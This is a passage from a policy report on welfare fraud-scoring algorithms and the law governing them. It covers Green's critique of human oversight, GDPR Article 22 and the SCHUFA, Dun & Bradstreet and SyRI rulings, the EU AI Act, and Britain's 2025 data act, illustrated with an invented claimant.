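### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills and guidance, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a computer alone. Others say that staff must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that their involvement must be "meaningful". Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that they often override good advice and follow bad advice.

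Green also argues that such policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe. If an agency trusts an algorithm only when a person is there to correct it, he thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". DWP also pointed to its caseworkers when its advances model treated groups differently.

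Human oversight can also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers had investigated badly, but police leadership had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

The best reply to Green is that some officials improve on the algorithm. He mentions the Allegheny study as evidence against his view, and the later trials strengthen that evidence, especially Grimon and Mills's finding that workers and the algorithm did better together than the algorithm would have alone. His claim that people generally make things worse now looks too broad, but the trials don't show that a fraud office with fewer records and less time would get the same result.

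Green would keep the officials, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval.

Green points out that even excellent reviewers can't fix an unjust rule. A Dutch official could have correctly found that Nadia had missed one €40 payment, and she would still have lost a year's childcare benefit. Public approval might not have helped her either, because members of parliament had demanded a harsh policy on fraud. Green's requirement for evidence is more useful than the requirement for public approval, provided that agencies test the process with the staff, records and deadlines they will actually use.

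## European and British law on when a score counts as a decision

DWP had no immediate concerns about discrimination by its advances model, because a caseworker always makes the decision. The caseworker's role also matters in law, because European and British data protection law gives people much less protection against a machine's advice than against decisions made by machines. An agency that can present its fraud score as advice may not have to explain the score, offer a way to contest it or find a law that authorises it.

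### Article 22, element by element

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 protects people against decisions based "solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. All three elements must be present:

- **A decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure", so it can be something short of a formal ruling.
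- **Solely automated processing.** This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict behaviour or reliability. A fraud risk score fits that definition. A data match may not be profiling, but it is still automated processing. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a token human step doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.
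- **A legal or similarly significant effect.** Ending a benefit has a legal effect. Stopping it for two months is significant to anyone who lives on it. It is less clear whether a request for a bank statement is.

Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. People who need a benefit to live on can't freely refuse consent, so an agency will usually need a law. The preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes such a law can serve. Dutch law, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions they need for their tasks, but not if the decisions are based on profiling.

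### SCHUFA: a score that others rely on

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but would not disclose which inputs it used or how it weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

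The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was automatic, and the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in this way.

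The court also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of the logic behind the score. The bank might have owed her one, but it generally didn't have the information.

Two other parts of the ruling matter for benefits agencies. The court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. It also said that a law authorising automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and must give people the right to human intervention, to give their side and to challenge the result. The court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not itself rule the scoring illegal.

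### Agencies that score and decide in-house

In OQ's case one company produced the score and another refused the loan. A welfare agency often does both, and the ruling doesn't settle whether its internal score can be a separate decision. The argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker here, because the agency holds both the score and the claimant's file and can explain them. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved. If California's agency were in Europe, it would be odd for Article 22 to cover the scores it bought from Pondera but not those from an identical model built by its own staff.

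The court relied on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A claimant would therefore need evidence of what officials do after a flag. Polish job centre clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, which looks much like the banks' behaviour. Screeners in Allegheny County rejected about a third of the "mandatory" labels they saw, so it would be harder to argue that the label decided those cases. Even a perfectly accurate score would count as a decision if officials always followed it.

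Whether a score counts as a decision also depends on what it determines. HMRC's travel flags led directly to suspended payments in 2025, whereas Rotterdam's score only determined who faced an investigation. To use the SCHUFA argument against Rotterdam, a claimant would have to show that the investigation significantly affected them. That is plausible for a search of someone's home, but less so for a letter asking for proof of address.

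### Dun & Bradstreet: what a person must be told

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

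In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austria cannot make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

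A benefits agency might meet this standard by telling a claimant that she scored 0.81, above the cut-off of 0.80, and that she would have scored 0.62 if the records had shown one change of address instead of three. She could then check whether she had moved three times, but she still wouldn't know what, if anything, was wrong with her claim.

This right to an explanation depends on Article 22. If an official makes a real decision after seeing the score, the agency may not have to explain the score's logic, although the claimant can still ask for the personal data the agency used. The GDPR also lets countries restrict access rights to protect important public interests, including social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. An agency worried that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection could rely on such a restriction, but only if it is set out in law.

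### SyRI: stopping a system without calling it a decision

The Dutch case about *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) took a different route. SyRI combined records from bodies such as the tax authority, municipalities and the police to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how a project worked:

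1. The participating agencies and the social affairs ministry chose a risk model, and the agencies sent their records to a foundation called the Information Bureau.
2. The bureau replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with the risk indicators in the model.
3. It restored the identities of the people who looked suspicious and sent their information to the ministry.
4. The ministry examined the cases further and sent risk notifications to the agencies, which could investigate.

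Published examples of indicators included a couple who lived together but had registered separate addresses, and a sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year. The government kept the models, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examination secret, even from parliament and the court, because it feared fraudsters would adapt.

A SyRI risk notification meant only that someone was worth investigating, so the state could describe it as advice. Six organisations, including a trade union, challenged the SyRI legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In February 2020 a court in The Hague accepted that the state could legitimately fight benefit fraud and use new technology to do it. But the court struck down the legislation because it did not fairly balance that aim against people's privacy. The system was too secret for anyone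 to check how it worked or whether it discriminated, and people could not know that it had analysed their data.

The court held that being the subject of a notification significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no legal effect. That was enough for its review under Article 8, and it did not decide whether a notification was an automated decision under Article 22. Article 8 is therefore useful against systems that choose whom to inspect, where the SCHUFA argument is weaker.

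Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the judgment's immediate effects were limited because it concerned one law and one unusually secret system. The court said little about automated fraud detection in general. Rotterdam kept using its model until 2021 and the student grants agency kept scoring students until 2023, since neither relied on SyRI. A more open system that used less data might have passed the court's review.

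### The EU AI Act and benefits

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates a system according to its intended use. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's intended use. Arguing that a person makes the decision is therefore a much weaker defence under the AI Act than under the GDPR's Article 22.

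The Act exempts AI that doesn't materially influence a decision, for example because it only does a preparatory task. Software that sorts scanned payslips into folders might qualify, but a fraud score would not, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Providers that use the exemption must document their reasons before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both duties but simplified the registration.

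One weakness of the Act for benefit claimants is that it covers only AI, and its preamble excludes systems that just carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 would probably fall outside it, as would most of MiDAS. The Act is also less clear about models that only select people for inspection. The better reading is that such a model helps evaluate eligibility, because the inspection is meant to find out whether the person is entitled to the benefit, but an agency could argue otherwise because the model doesn't itself reduce or revoke anything.

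For high-risk systems, the Act requires suitable data, adequate accuracy and a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system. The agency must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, though Green doubts that such oversight works. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. Under *Article 86, EU AI Act*, people can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the right in Dun & Bradstreet, this right applies even when an official made the decision.

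Most of these duties do not apply yet:

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, including social scoring | Applies since February 2025 |
| Support for staff to learn about AI | Applies, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias | Applies since July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | Formally applies since August 2026, but of doubtful use so far |
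| Data quality, accuracy, human oversight, registration and rights assessment | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The ban on social scoring covers unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate to someone's behaviour or based on data from an unrelated part of their life. It could apply to an extreme welfare score, but a model that used relevant data to select claims for a fair check would probably be lawful.

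The July amendment did not change or postpone Article 86, but it postponed the provisions that define high-risk systems, and Article 86 applies only to those systems. A claimant who asked for an explanation now would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. If an agency puts a model into use before that date and doesn't significantly change its design, the Act's high-risk rules may not apply to it until August 2030.

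In the meantime, EU agencies can use sensitive data to test their systems for bias if no other data will do and they meet strict security conditions. This helps because several agencies in this report had trouble finding out whether their systems treated ethnic groups differently. The amendment doesn't oblige agencies to run such tests, however. National authorities have had powers to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start in practice only once countries have set up those authorities.

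### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The AI Act doesn't apply to British benefits offices. Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026.

A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but it lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count. The government could therefore decide whether the human involvement in its own departments' systems is meaningful.

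The larger change is that British law now generally allows significant decisions without human involvement, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions mostly remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. A 1998 Act already allowed a computer to make social security decisions if an official was responsible for its operation.

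DWP's process for advances would probably pass the test, because caseworkers examine each request without seeing the score. HMRC's claim that its 2025 travel-data scheme involved no automated decision-making is more doubtful, because the staff who suspended payments had little to consider except the flag. British courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them because it came after Brexit.

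### One claim under both tests

Elena, an invented claimant, lives on a benefit of €800 a month. The agency's model gives her claim a score of 0.81, which automatically opens a file. A clerk sees the flag but no wage records or other evidence, and follows guidance to suspend the payment. Clerks suspended payment in 490 of the last 500 flagged cases. The agency sends Elena a letter giving her 14 days to provide documents. She is in hospital and doesn't reply, so the software ends her claim.

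| Step | European law | British law |
|---|---|---|
| The score opens a file | Profiling, and arguably a decision in itself because clerks nearly always follow it | Profiling, but the test applies mainly to the decision that follows |
| The clerk suspends payment | Probably automated in substance, so the agency needs a law that authorises it | Probably no meaningful involvement, but allowed with safeguards |
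| Silence ends the claim | An automated decision with legal effect, so the agency again needs a law | An automated decision, allowed with safeguards |

If a clerk had to click "no reply received" before the claim ended, that should make no difference under either system, because the clerk would be confirming only that no letter had arrived, without considering whether Elena was entitled to the benefit.

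The legal difference between the two columns is large, but Elena might notice little of it. An EU country could pass a law that authorises the two automatic steps and gives her the right to a human review afterwards. Britain gives her much the same right. Neither set of rules on automated decisions requires the agency to check the evidence before stopping her money, although American law does for certain federal data matches. Even if she wins the review, she could already have missed two months' rent.

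Now suppose the agency gives clerks wage records and enough time to read them, and the clerks reject 60% of the flags. Elena's clerk misreads a record and suspends her anyway. The agency's process is much better, but Elena has probably lost the special protection against automated decisions because a person actually made the decision.

### The case for relying on ordinary administrative law

That result supports a rival view that the law should depend less on whether a machine made the decision. Elena needs to know whether the agency had good grounds to stop her benefit. Administrative law already covers that question, regardless of whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake.

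Administrative law's main tools are a duty to investigate, rules on the burden of proof and a duty to give reasons. Dutch law requires an authority to gather the relevant facts before it decides. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords described benefit decisions as a cooperative investigation in which the department has to ask the right questions and use the information available to it. An agency that takes away a benefit it has already awarded must generally show why. By these standards, a score of 0.81 and an unanswered letter are poor evidence against Elena, and HMRC should have checked its own payroll records first.

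Cases elsewhere in this report also support this view. Deanna Amato won her case against Robodebt because averaged income did not prove that she owed anything. Dutch parents got relief in 2019 when the Council of State ruled that officials had to consider whether a repayment demand was disproportionate. Neither result depended on whether a computer had made the decision. Human involvement did not prevent large numbers of wrong findings in Michigan or the Netherlands.

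But ordinary law did not protect many of the same people for years, because Australian tribunals cancelled only one debt at a time and the Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule. Legislatures can also weaken these protections. British regulations, for instance, allow the DWP to suspend Universal Credit when someone doesn't supply information, and to end the award if they still don't supply it.

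A claimant also needs evidence to use her rights. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms, from hiring to benefits. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. Stewart warns that access may not have caused the wins, because people with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. He was also the only person who classified the cases. Still, it is hard to see how Elena could challenge a score if she didn't know it existed.

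Stewart proposes letting people test a system with changed inputs to see whether the result changes. This goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because the person would choose what to test. In fraud control, such testing would help criminals find the cut-off, but Stewart suggests that a licensed representative could run the tests in high-risk areas.

Ordinary administrative law protects better against a wrong suspension or debt, because it makes the agency justify what it did to Elena. It works much less well against unfair selection. If the model flags migrants twice as often as other people and every later finding is correct, an appeal about the facts of one claim won't reveal the disparity. Data protection and equality law can address it, and a regulator or a group like the one that challenged SyRI can act without waiting for someone in Elena's position to appeal.
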